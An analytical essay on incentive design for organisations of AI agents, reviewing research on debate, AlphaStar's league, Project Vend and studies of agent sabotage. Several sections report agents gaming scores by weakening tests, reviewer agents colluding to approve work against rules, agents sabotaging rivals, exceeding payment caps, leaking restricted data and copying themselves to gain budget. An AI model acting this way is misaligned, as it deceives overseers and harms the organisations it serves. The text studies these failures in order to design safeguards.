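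In one of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five agents 74.7%, and a debate among the five 71.5%. The vote used the answers the agents gave before the debate, so the debate took more computation and made the result worse.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how this can happen. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents are right at the start, the round changes that fraction by

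(1 − p)a − pb

This is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%. A team that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a team that starts at 80% falls to 78%. Discussion can therefore harm a good team even when wrong agents are three times as likely to change their minds as right ones.

Carro and colleagues saw something similar when panels of model judges discussed a case. On three-judge panels that used a single model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. On three-judge panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time. This reversal could be chance with only three judges, but it was clearer with seven.

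*PACE* also proves that if the agents' private evidence reveals nothing about the correct answer beyond what their shared evidence reveals, no conversation between them can reveal more, because everything they write comes from evidence they already had or from chance. A real model may still benefit from talking, because it doesn't draw every conclusion from the shared evidence at once, but it could also use the same compute to think alone.

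Private evidence doesn't guarantee a benefit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split useful evidence among agents that used an open-weight model, but the agents failed to put it together. Their debate beat a set of independent answers produced with less compute, but did worse than a placebo debate with mismatched content and worse than guessing among the four options.

Two smaller studies had different results when they compared debate with voting using the same number of model calls. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points on three sets of questions, but did not beat a vote among nine independent answers. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which extracts product details, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%, with ten calls each. Debate can still use more tokens for the same number of calls, because the agents also read one another's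 messages. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total.

In debates of this kind, every agent usually tries to give the correct answer. The results are therefore good evidence that conversation between agents is often a poor use of compute, but weak evidence about the effects of giving agents opposed metrics.

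### Training against specialised opponents

A company can also give one agent a different metric to improve another. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. In this game, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. A program that practises only against the latest version of itself can cycle through such strategies without improving.

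In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a *league* of twelve agents that trained for 44 days. Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's races, learned to beat the whole league. Three *main exploiters* trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league. Agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, so it created almost 900 players.

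Every agent scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Their metrics differed only in which opponents they had to beat. Main agents played half their games against past players, and the league weighted each of these opponents by (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the main agent's chance of beating it. When p is 2, an opponent that the main agent beats 40% of the time gets 36 times the weight of one it beats 90% of the time. Main agents therefore got a lot of practice against strategies that exposed a weakness, even rare ones.

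DeepMind tested the effect of the exploiters in a simplified setup, with one map and one race.

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1824 | 62% |

A lead of 284 Elo points means winning about 84% of games by the usual formula. The last column measures how hard the league is to exploit. Adding exploiters also means training more agents, so some of the gain may come from extra compute.

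The full version ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, but uncommon counter-strategies could still beat it. A smaller league also helps less. *TStarBot-X* (2020) recreated the league with one main agent and four exploiters, and its agent kept improving, but the league's range of strategies stayed very limited.

More recent research uses the method to make language models more resistant to misuse. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that models trained alongside attackers that kept learning improved fastest and became the most robust. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), training against an opponent that kept learning improved safety robustness by 17.33% over training against a fixed one.

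The invoicing company could add an agent called Breaker and score it on the real defects it finds in Quality's releases. Scoring Breaker on yearly profit instead would give it little indication of whether a particular test had helped. AlphaStar's exploiters likewise learned from each game, which took about ten minutes, rather than from the main agents' final strength.

An exploiter is also safer than most agents with a narrow metric, because it affects only practice games and the developer never has to release it. Growth, Quality and Cost all act on the real business, so the company suffers if Growth pursues new users too far.

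### Specialisation and clearer signals

A narrow metric may help even without an opponent, because a shared result such as the company's profit is hard for one agent to learn from. *LangMARL* (2026) trained teams of language-model agents with separate credit for each agent. Performance clearly fell when one shared reward replaced the separate credit, both in a simulated kitchen and in a game where pistons move a ball. But the separate credit measured each agent's contribution to the team's result, much like a difference reward, so the experiment supports individual scores that can still serve a common goal.

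Another option is to add a local score to the team's. In one version of *Stronger-MAS* (2025), an agent's reward is

α × team reward + local reward

The team reward is 1 if the task succeeds. The local reward depends only on whether the agent wrote its action in a valid format. This gives the agent quick feedback on a basic skill without giving it a conflicting goal. In the invoicing company, a similar local score could depend on whether every repair comes with a test.

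Agents can also learn to specialise without individual scores. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a chief executive agent and up to eight specialists on one collective reward. All the agents used the same weights and differed only in their roles and what they had read. During training, the share of runs that included a peer review rose from 40% to 67%. The share of plans that simply split the building work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with separate building, testing and reviewing stages rose from 22% to 49%.

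These teams also did better than a single agent, for example scoring 39.0% instead of 23.8% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs. But across benchmarks, one agent with the same number of output tokens as a team recovered about four fifths of the gain. The main advantage was speed, since the team reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Zarov and colleagues didn't compare the shared reward with separate metrics, which might have worked better, but the result shows that a company can get reviewers and a division of labour without separate metrics.

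### Project Vend: a shop with three agents

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tried giving AI agents separate roles in a real business, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, a version of Claude called Claudius ran the shop alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash and a merchandise agent called Clothius.

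Cash set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. It also told Claudius to get Cash's approval for every financial decision and to keep margins at 50% or higher. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the business lost all the revenue from the sales involved. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

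A target for margins on sales may have moved some of the generosity to refunds and credits, where it didn't apply. Anthropic instead suspects that training the agents to be helpful caused many of their problems, by leading them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It also concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Adding a second agent with a stricter job title therefore gave little protection against a mistake that both were likely to make. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

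Clothius was more successful. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods with its own tools, while Claudius concentrated on food and drinks. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to this clear separation of roles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports margins above 40% on personalised T-shirts and stress balls, although branded hats sold at a 50% loss. Anthropic doesn't mention a separate metric for Clothius, so this is evidence for specialised roles rather than for different metrics.

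The trial had no control group, and Anthropic changed several things at once. It introduced newer models, a customer database, purchase prices in the inventory system and better web search. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying to customers, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. The shop made steady weekly profits from October 2025, according to The Decoder, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from having three agents.

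### Conditions for using different metrics

When agents have opposed metrics, a neutral party needs to decide between them. If the orchestrator's own score depends on new users, it has a reason to accept Growth's evidence for a price cut and ignore the evidence against it. AlphaStar was the ideal case because the rules of the game determined who won. A company can come close when a test shows whether a defect is real, but a pricing decision needs judgment. A reviewer is a poor judge if it makes the same mistakes as the agents arguing each side, or if it approves work without checking it.

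Together, the metrics also have to cover the organisation's goal. Suppose Growth proposes a free first year for new customers. The number of new users rises, the number of defects stays the same, and the company's spending might not rise. None of the three scores gives an agent a reason to object, although the company loses a year of subscription income. The owners could add an agent scored on income from customers who stay, but it would be simpler to include that income in Growth's metric.

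Finally, the agents need different information or skills. If Growth and Quality use the same model and read the same records, the company may do better to have one agent examine the question several times. The case for two agents is stronger if Growth has spent the week on sales data and Quality on customers' complaints, and if each can show the orchestrator the records behind its claims.

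## When different metrics set agents against each other

Metrics that together cover the organisation's goal can still give one agent a reason to damage another's work. The invoicing company's three agents work on the same program for the same customers, so what one agent does often affects the others' scores. *Internal conflict* exists when an agent can raise its own metric by doing something that lowers both another agent's metric and the organisation's result.

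Suppose the Growth agent can ship a feature that attracts users worth 8 to the company and raises Growth's metric by 8 (all figures are illustrative). The feature also causes defects that cost the company 12 and lower the Quality agent's score, so shipping it leaves the company 4 worse off. Quality can do similar damage by blocking releases. If another feature is worth 8 and its defects would cost only 3, blocking it protects Quality's score, but Growth misses out on 8 and the company on 5.

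Agents can also clash without an internal conflict, when they disagree about facts. For example, Growth might expect the defects to cost 5 while Quality expects 12. A trial release to a few customers could settle that disagreement. In an internal conflict, Growth would ship the feature even if it knew the cost was 12.

If the Growth and Quality agents both want the same unit of compute, they are competing for budget. Giving it to Growth may lower Quality's score, but the company gains if Growth makes better use of it. This becomes internal conflict only if an agent wins, by lobbying for example, compute that would be worth more elsewhere. If Growth rewrites a file while Quality is repairing it, both lose a day's work to poor coordination, which a shared schedule would prevent.

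### Charging for the harm

The company can subtract the 12 from Growth's score. Shipping the feature then changes that score by 8 − 12 = −4, the same as the company's loss, so Growth drops the feature. A difference reward has the same effect, because it measures an agent's full effect on the total.

A charge is more flexible than a ban. Growth would still ship the feature whose defects cost 3, because it would gain 5 after the charge. It would also have a reason to make the first feature safer to ship. If extra testing that costs 3 would prevent all of that feature's defects, Growth would gain 5 by paying for the tests. But the company shouldn't credit the charge to Quality, because if Quality were fully compensated for every defect, it would have no reason to prevent the ones it could stop cheaply.

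It is hard to trace the harm to the right agent. If a judge were as accurate as Claude Opus 5 in the earlier tests and caught Growth 71% of the time, the expected charge would be about 8.5, just enough to stop Growth from shipping the feature. If the judge caught it only 64% of the time, matching BLADE's accuracy, the expected charge would be about 7.7, and Growth would ship the feature. The company could raise the charge to about 19 to make up for the missed cases, but a wrongly blamed agent would then also lose more. Defects may also appear months after the company has scored the work that caused them.

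Without charges, agents can keep countering each other's moves. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an invented retailer with two agents, one that has to keep products in stock and another that has to reduce the money tied up in unsold goods. The first orders three months of extra stock, so the second delays the orders. The first then marks every order as critical, and the second requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. Finally, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents technically meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts, runs out of some products and has too much of others.

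### Work that nobody measures

A company can't charge for harm it can't measure, and much valuable work doesn't show up in any metric. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom studied how an employer should reward someone who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

In a simple version, an employee puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. The employer gets a benefit B(t₁, t₂), and the employee bears a cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays

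αx + β

Here β is a fixed wage and α is the rate of reward for measured work. The employee adds effort to each task until the burden of a little more equals the extra pay, which is α for the measured task and zero for the unmeasured one. If both tasks draw on the same time and attention, raising α increases effort on the measured task (t₁) and reduces effort on the unmeasured one (t₂).

If the employee doesn't mind risky pay, the best reward is

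α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the cost, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. The reward should equal the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. Suppose another unit of Growth's effort is worth 10 when it finds new users and 8 when it helps existing customers, but the company measures only new users. If each unit of effort spent on new users displaces half a unit of effort on existing customers, the best reward is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. A reward of 10 would draw too much effort away from existing customers.

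In some cases a company does best by offering an agent no reward for its tasks. Suppose Growth has 12 units of compute and uses x of them on new users and the rest on existing customers, and the company's result is x(12 − x). An even split produces 36. If the company rewards only new users, Growth puts all 12 units into them and the result is zero, because the new customers soon leave. If the company rewards neither task, Growth has no reason to prefer one and can follow an instruction to split its compute evenly.

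Holmström and Milgrom prove a similar result for a building contractor whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential to the job. A fixed wage is then best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and doesn't care how to divide it between tasks. Both assumptions are reasonable for a language model that follows instructions. But to train Growth or select among versions of it, the company has to use some score, and a score that ignores existing customers brings the problem back. Project Vend's target for margins, which didn't cover refunds, may have caused a mild form of it.

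Human firms often avoid strong rewards for the same reason. Holmström and Milgrom point out that fast-food chains such as McDonald's run some restaurants themselves and franchise others. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Because franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, they have a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

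Another solution is to divide the work differently. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and another worker the tasks that are hardest to measure. The company could split Growth into one agent scored on new users and an unscored agent that looks after existing customers. The first agent could then focus on new users without neglecting part of its job.

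This solves the problem of divided attention, but it doesn't stop one agent from damaging another's work. The strongly rewarded agent would still ship the feature that reduces Quality by 12. The split works best when the tasks are separate, and Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that some are not. A factory can't make one worker responsible for speed and another for care if both depend on how one person makes a part.

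### Budgets awarded by rank

Ranking agents against each other creates internal conflict even when they all have the same metric. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when workers' rewards depend on how they compare with each other, smaller pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. In a contest between two workers, lowering the rival's score by a point helps as much as raising one's own. A worker who finds sabotage easier than better work therefore has a reason to choose it, and a larger prize strengthens that reason.

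Suppose the invoicing company gives 18 units of compute to its top-ranked agent, 12 to the second and 6 to the third. Growth and Quality are competing for first place, so Growth would gain 0.6 units on average by raising its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. It could do this by improving its work, which would use 0.5 units, or by sending Quality many trivial bug reports, which would use 0.2. Growth would come out ahead either way, by 0.1 units with better work and 0.4 with the bug reports. If the company awarded 13, 12 and 11 units instead, the same rise would be worth only 0.1 units, less than either method uses.

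Smaller differences in compute therefore weaken the incentive for good work as well as the incentive for sabotage. For agents with different jobs, the company may lose little by accepting this, because an equal split can do nearly as well as the best split. But a knockout among sixteen versions of Growth needs large differences, because its purpose is to give the best versions much more compute. The company can keep those differences and run each version in a separate copy of the company's system, so that no version can reach the others' work.

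The number of rivals also matters. In a contest of sixteen, an agent that damages one rival shares the benefit with the other fourteen. But an agent that slows down a database they all use could damage all fifteen rivals at once.

An agent can gain from sabotaging others even without a formal ranking. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) studies teams whose members may sabotage one another to get the owner to choose a reward structure that suits them better. The owner can remove this incentive by committing to pay every member the same, even if they differ in ability and contribution. An orchestrator that revises each agent's share of the credit after seeing the week's results could create the same incentive.

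### Adding a shared term to each metric

Equal pay is the extreme case of a shared score. The company could instead keep each local metric and add a shared term, much as *Stronger-MAS* does:

score = local metric + w × company's result

Growth drops the harmful feature only when the weight w is above 2, because the feature changes its score by 8 − 4w. When w is 1, Growth still ships it. More generally, an agent will reject an act that raises its local metric by g if the company loses more than g/w. With w at 4, Growth would accept a gain of 8 only if the company lost no more than 2. A shared term can therefore limit the damage from a bad local metric without removing it completely.

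A shared term, unlike a charge, doesn't require anyone to trace the harm to a particular agent. But a larger w makes the score harder to learn from, as with any team total. A shared term also doesn't prevent sabotage if the company ranks agents by their scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so agents still gain by lowering their rivals' scores.

### How language models behave in a contest

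In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how language models debate when they believe that only one of them can win. They compared ordinary debates with debates in which they told the models that the game was zero-sum and that the loser would be removed from the platform. In some contests, a neutral judge commented on every proposal after each round. Another language model rated the debaters' messages for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and personal attacks, and the researchers combined these ratings into a hostility score.

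The table shows the results for a group of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

| Measure | Ordinary debate | Contest | Contest with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on factual questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hostility on factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual accuracy of research proposals | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Hostility in research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |

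The contest did more harm when no answer was clearly right. In a third task, writing persuasive essays, the factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the debates drifted off topic much more often. A company should therefore be especially careful about ranking agents on work such as strategy or marketing, where an agent can more easily win by boasting.

The experiment doesn't show whether the rivalry or the threat of removal caused the change. It measured how the agents argued and how accurate they were, but not whether they damaged one another's work.

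*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) gave agents a chance to commit sabotage in a simulation of fifty researchers who submit papers and review those of their rivals. In runs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reviewers without allies sabotaged a rival's paper in 12% of cases under one set of rules and 20% under another. Reviewers in rings of five allies did so in 75% and 80% of cases. The experiment offered sabotage as an explicit option, so it doesn't show that models would think of it themselves. But it suggests a risk in scoring agents by team, which might reduce sabotage within each team and increase it between teams.

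### Harm from narrow tasks under a shared goal

An organisation can produce bad results even when its agents have no reason to oppose each other. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, compared groups of agents with single agents in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They chose twelve tasks in which behaving badly could improve the business result.

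Ten of the tasks asked a consultancy for a business plan. Each task was based on conduct that an American federal agency had punished, such as discriminatory lending. Managers, specialists and interns in the consultancy emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. A panel of language models scored the proposal for business value and for ethics, using a rubric based on Anthropic's published constitution for Claude.

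In the other two tasks, a team of programmers had to build software, which the researchers scored by running it. One program had to recommend fifty news articles that would get as many views as possible, from a dataset in which false stories tended to get more. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the program could save money by missing cases.

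The table shows how much higher or lower the groups scored than the single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. In the consultancy tasks, single agents refused more requests and refusals got high ethics scores, but excluding refusals reduced the ethics gap by only about 22%. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also judged the groups' proposals less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents'. Only one person rated each proposal, so the researchers couldn't measure how much raters agreed.

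With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same for news recommendations. Better training of individual models can therefore help groups of them, but not on every task. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores alone and in groups. Single GPT-5-mini agents often did better on business than groups did, because the agents in groups failed to send emails or formatted them wrongly.

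In one of the news runs with Opus 4.1, a group of agents recommended far more misinformation than a single agent did. The request set a limit of 5% misinformation in the recommended articles. The single agent built a program that penalised articles likely to be false, but still exceeded the limit, with 20% misinformation and 2.7 million views. In the group, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that moved articles up the ranking if they were likely to be false. The group ended up with 88% misinformation and 4.1 million views.

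Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two likely causes. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and requirements that a manager didn't write into a task tended to disappear. For example, a consultancy agent that prepared financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was ethical. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the other agents often ignored them and then stopped emailing the agents who had raised them.

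The agents were all working towards one goal, so this is not internal conflict as defined here. The study excludes systems in which agents compete. Its main result therefore shows the danger of narrow tasks, which a company could face even if it scored all its agents on yearly profit. The result also complicates the advice to separate tasks by how easily the company can measure them, because a legal or ethical limit often applies to every task and so can't be one agent's job alone.

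### Mixing objectives in one organisation

Another experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closer to testing rival objectives. They sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with between 3 and 16 agents and different structures, roles and lines of communication. They also varied how many agents had a malicious prompt encouraging them to ignore ethics.

The researchers then looked for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of organisations that no other beat on one score without doing worse on the other. According to the appendix, all of them had either only benign agents or only malicious ones, although the main text says this was "often" true. Adding a few malicious agents to a benign organisation made its proposals less ethical without a matching gain in business value.

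A mixed organisation that falls short of the frontier does worse than a simple compromise would. Suppose a benign organisation scores 0.3 on business and 0.9 on ethics, and a malicious one scores 0.7 and 0.2. A mixed organisation halfway between them would score 0.5 and 0.55. It would be on the frontier, because neither of the others beats it on both scores. If no mixed organisation reached the frontier, mixing itself probably made the results worse.

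The experiment is only indirect evidence about different metrics. A malicious prompt removed a limit on how an agent pursued the shared business goal, but it didn't give the agent a metric that rose when another agent's fell. A limited search found no experiment that compared language-model agents given different metrics in one organisation with the same agents scored on a shared goal.

The closest test in that search was *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which studied how agents in a simulated company can break its rules together. In one scenario, five customer-service agents could each compensate the same customer up to a local limit, but the company also capped the total. Across ten models, the agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in a third of its runs, and several other models did so in every run. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents made larger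 payments and checked the customer's payment history less often.

Here too, local targets led to harm for the company. But in this scenario the targets conflicted with a company-wide limit, and no agent had to damage another's score to improve its own.

### Attaching limits to every task

An orchestrator can copy every relevant limit into each task it hands out. Shen and colleagues mention in their introduction experiments in which simple reviews failed to close the ethics gap, but they don't report any such experiments in the paper and leave remedies to future work. Some evidence comes from *EAIR*, in which one AI agent diagnosed each problem from the record of a run, another changed the workflow and a third reviewed the change.

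In one of the problems, an employee asked an agent for information, and the agent passed the request to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, the employee received information they had no right to see. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but never did. The fix was to attach the employee's permissions to the delegated request. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the employee, and the agents still answered the request every time.

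Written instructions may not be enough, because agents can change their meaning as they pass them on. In another scenario, agents handled a discount request. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. An orchestrator should therefore attach important limits as fixed data that the agents can't rewrite, and have an ordinary program check them where possible.

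Some limits apply to a total, so checking each task separately doesn't work. If five agents share a cap of $40, the company could allow each agent $8, but a customer with one serious complaint might then get too little. If the payment tool instead checked a running total before every payment, any agent could use the full $40 when the others hadn't paid anything. After the repair in Ma, Shukla and colleagues' experiment, the agents stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs.

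Holmström and Milgrom explain why employers sometimes ban useful activities. They assume that a ban is easier to enforce than a limit, as with personal phone calls at work. If employees would spend too much time on an activity, an employer may then ban it even though it is valuable in small amounts. A company of AI agents has less need for such bans. Suppose a few free months a week help Growth win good customers, but Growth would give away hundreds if it could. A program can enforce a limit of five a week as easily as a ban.

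Limits are less useful when the right choice depends on the case. A rule that no release may add a defect would stop both the harmful feature and the one worth 8 whose defects cost 3. A charge for defects would stop only the harmful one, if the company could estimate the costs.

### Letting a neutral party decide

If the company can't estimate the costs or write a rule in advance, somebody has to settle disputes as they arise. Growth and Quality could each show the orchestrator their evidence about a feature, and the orchestrator could decide whether to ship it. This takes compute or human attention every time, so it makes more sense for a few large decisions than for every small defect.

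In *The Hunger Game Debate*, the fair judge commented after every round. This reduced hostility in every comparison and made the research proposals more factual, but it halved accuracy on factual questions. The researchers suggest that the judge made the debaters agree too soon and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. The company could instead let agents work independently and bring in a judge only when they disagree about what to do.

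An agent judging a dispute is less likely to stay neutral if one side has power over it. In another *EAIR* scenario, a colleague wrongly blamed an outside supplier for an incident, and an agent had to review the evidence and publish the cause. The agent blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern, but in 20% when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the agent. It also looked at less of the evidence when the claim came from the vice-president. In a smaller test of 48 runs, errors rose with the colleague's power but not with their title, although this difference could be due to chance.

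If an invoicing company let Growth influence Quality's budget, Quality could show the same kind of deference when reviewing Growth's features. Ma, Shukla and colleagues fixed their workflow by adding an independent check of the evidence before the agent could publish its finding. In 20 new runs, the agent never wrongly blamed the supplier.

Agents also need a way to reach the judge. In the consultancy, colleagues could shut out the agents who raised ethical concerns by no longer emailing them. If each agent can send an objection directly to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator has to answer it before the work continues, the others can't suppress the objection by excluding its author. But an agent scored on keeping defects low could object to every release, so the company would have to penalise baseless objections or limit how many an agent can make.

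## Gaming, copying and collusion

The allocation rules so far assume that a higher score means more useful work, that the number of agents is fixed, and that each agent acts separately. AI agents can violate all three assumptions, even under a rule that is sound in theory.

### Raising a score without doing the work

*Score gaming* is another name for reward hacking. Quality can lower its defect count by repairing the program, but also by weakening the tests that find defects.

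If the company ties budgets to scores, the errors accumulate. Suppose it has two versions of Quality and splits a weekly budget of 24 units between them in proportion to the repairs each reported the week before. The honest version repairs one defect per unit. The gaming version repairs half a defect per unit, but weakens the tests so that it appears to repair one and a half.

| Week | Honest version's units | Gaming version's units | Reported repairs | Real repairs |
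|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 16.6 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 34 | 14 |

This error recurs every week, so it doesn't cancel out over several weeks as random measurement errors tend to. The false repairs also get the gaming version more compute, which it can use to report more of them. A knockout or a bandit rule wouldn't catch the error, because more trials only make the orchestrator more confident in the wrong ranking. Extra compute can also help an agent find new flaws in the tests. If each unit used for searching has a 5% chance of finding one, 12 units will find at least one flaw 46% of the time, and 20 units will do so 64% of the time.

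A reviewing agent can game its score by approving work it hasn't properly checked. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that each looked for bugs in a piece of code and then judged the other's work. An agent earned 10 points for each correct judgment, and the correct judgment was usually to accept. But a rule allowed it to accept only after reading the other agent's complete log. Messages were limited to 200 characters and the logs ran to thousands, so the only permitted answer was to reject.

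Pairs of agents that got no reward never approved each other's work. An earlier study by Shi and colleagues, which Cahyono cites, found mutual approval in 94% of runs with a reward, across ten models. Cahyono followed 45 pairs that had already approved each other's work twice. While the reward continued, they did so again in 83% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, and in every round with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

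Cahyono left out pairs that hadn't started within ten rounds, so these rates are probably higher than for typical pairs. The agents could still recognise bad work. When Cahyono let them send complete logs and planted faulty code, they accepted the faulty code in only 2 of 135 cases. The reward had taught them to ignore a rule they could obey only by rejecting everything.

The usual defence against gaming is *held-out evaluation*, in which the company scores agents on tests they have never seen. On hidden tests, the gaming version of Quality would earn credit for half a repair per unit, and its budget would shrink. But hidden tests become less reliable when the company uses them to select agents. Suppose sixteen versions of Quality would each pass half of all possible tests, and the company picks the one that does best on 25 hidden ones. The winner will typically pass about 68% of those 25,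 although it is no better than the rest. The company needs fresh tests to learn its true pass rate.

The tests also have to stay hidden. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another company, apparently to learn how the scorer worked, even though the evaluation they were in was meant to isolate them from one another. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) cites recent incidents with OpenAI's models as evidence that agents readily cooperate with others like themselves.

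### Adding copies to gain budget

Software agents are easy to copy, so any rule that gives something to each agent rewards copying. If the orchestrator splits 36 units equally among Growth, Quality and Cost, each gets 12. If Growth starts a second copy of itself, each of the four agents gets 9, so the two copies of Growth get 18 between them.

Shared prizes have the same weakness. In the earlier example of ten agents choosing between two methods, six agents shared a prize that had a 60% chance of being paid, so each expected 0.10. If one of them adds a copy of itself, seven agents share the prize and the copier, with two shares, expects 2 × 0.6/7, or about 0.17. The other five drop to about 0.086 each. The group gains nothing, because an extra agent doesn't raise the method's chance of working.

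If all six agents add a copy, each is back to 0.10 and they use twice the compute. If each copy costs 0.01 to run, an agent gains by adding copies until the next one would cost more than it brings in, which happens when each agent has about eight. Together, the fifty or so copies cost about 0.5, while the expected prize is 0.6.

Difference rewards discourage this kind of copying, because two interchangeable copies each score zero, but the Shapley value can encourage it. In the earlier example, the two rival copies of Growth had a Shapley value of 45 each. If one of them adds a copy of itself, each of the three gets 30, so the one that copied itself has a combined 60, up from 45.

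An agent in an auction can bid under several names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara analysed these *false-name bids* in a 2004 article. The VCG rule charges winners for what others lose because of them. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) explains that when agents can make false-name bids, truthful bidding is no longer always an agent's best choice under this rule.

This example is adapted from *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*. Suppose Growth values each of two blocks of compute at 4, while Cost values the pair at 5 and has no use for a single block. If Growth bids honestly, it wins both blocks and pays 5, the value that Cost loses. If Growth instead bids under two names, each offering 4 for a different block, it still wins both, but each name pays only 1. Without the first name's bid, Cost would win both blocks, which it values at 5. With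 that bid, the second name wins a block worth 4, so the other bidders appear to lose only 1.

False names can also send compute to the wrong agent. If each block is worth only 2 to Growth, Cost should win. But Growth can use two names and bid 6 for one block under each. It then wins both blocks and pays nothing, because either bid alone would have beaten Cost's. This is risky, because if Quality had also bid 4 for a single block, Growth would have paid 8 for compute worth 4 to it. Many guarantees about false names assume that bidders avoid overbidding like this, according to *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies*.

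*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder can't gain by using false names if the other bidders' combined valuation has diminishing returns. In the earlier VCG example, each agent valued a second block less than its first. If Growth used a second name to win both blocks, with the same false claim of 55, it would pay 100 for compute worth 90. The diminishing-returns condition can fail when work needs a minimum amount of compute, such as the 18 units Quality once needed before it could fix anything.

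Redesigning the auction to resist false names can greatly reduce the total value it achieves. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any such auction for m items achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value in the worst case, or a fifth for nine items.

A single organisation can control its agents' identities instead. The orchestrator issues every identity, records which agent each copy came from, and gives one budget and one bid to each *lineage*, meaning an agent and all its copies. An agent that copies itself must then divide its 0.10 between two copies. If it has a good reason to run in parallel, it can ask for a larger budget and show what the extra copy would add.

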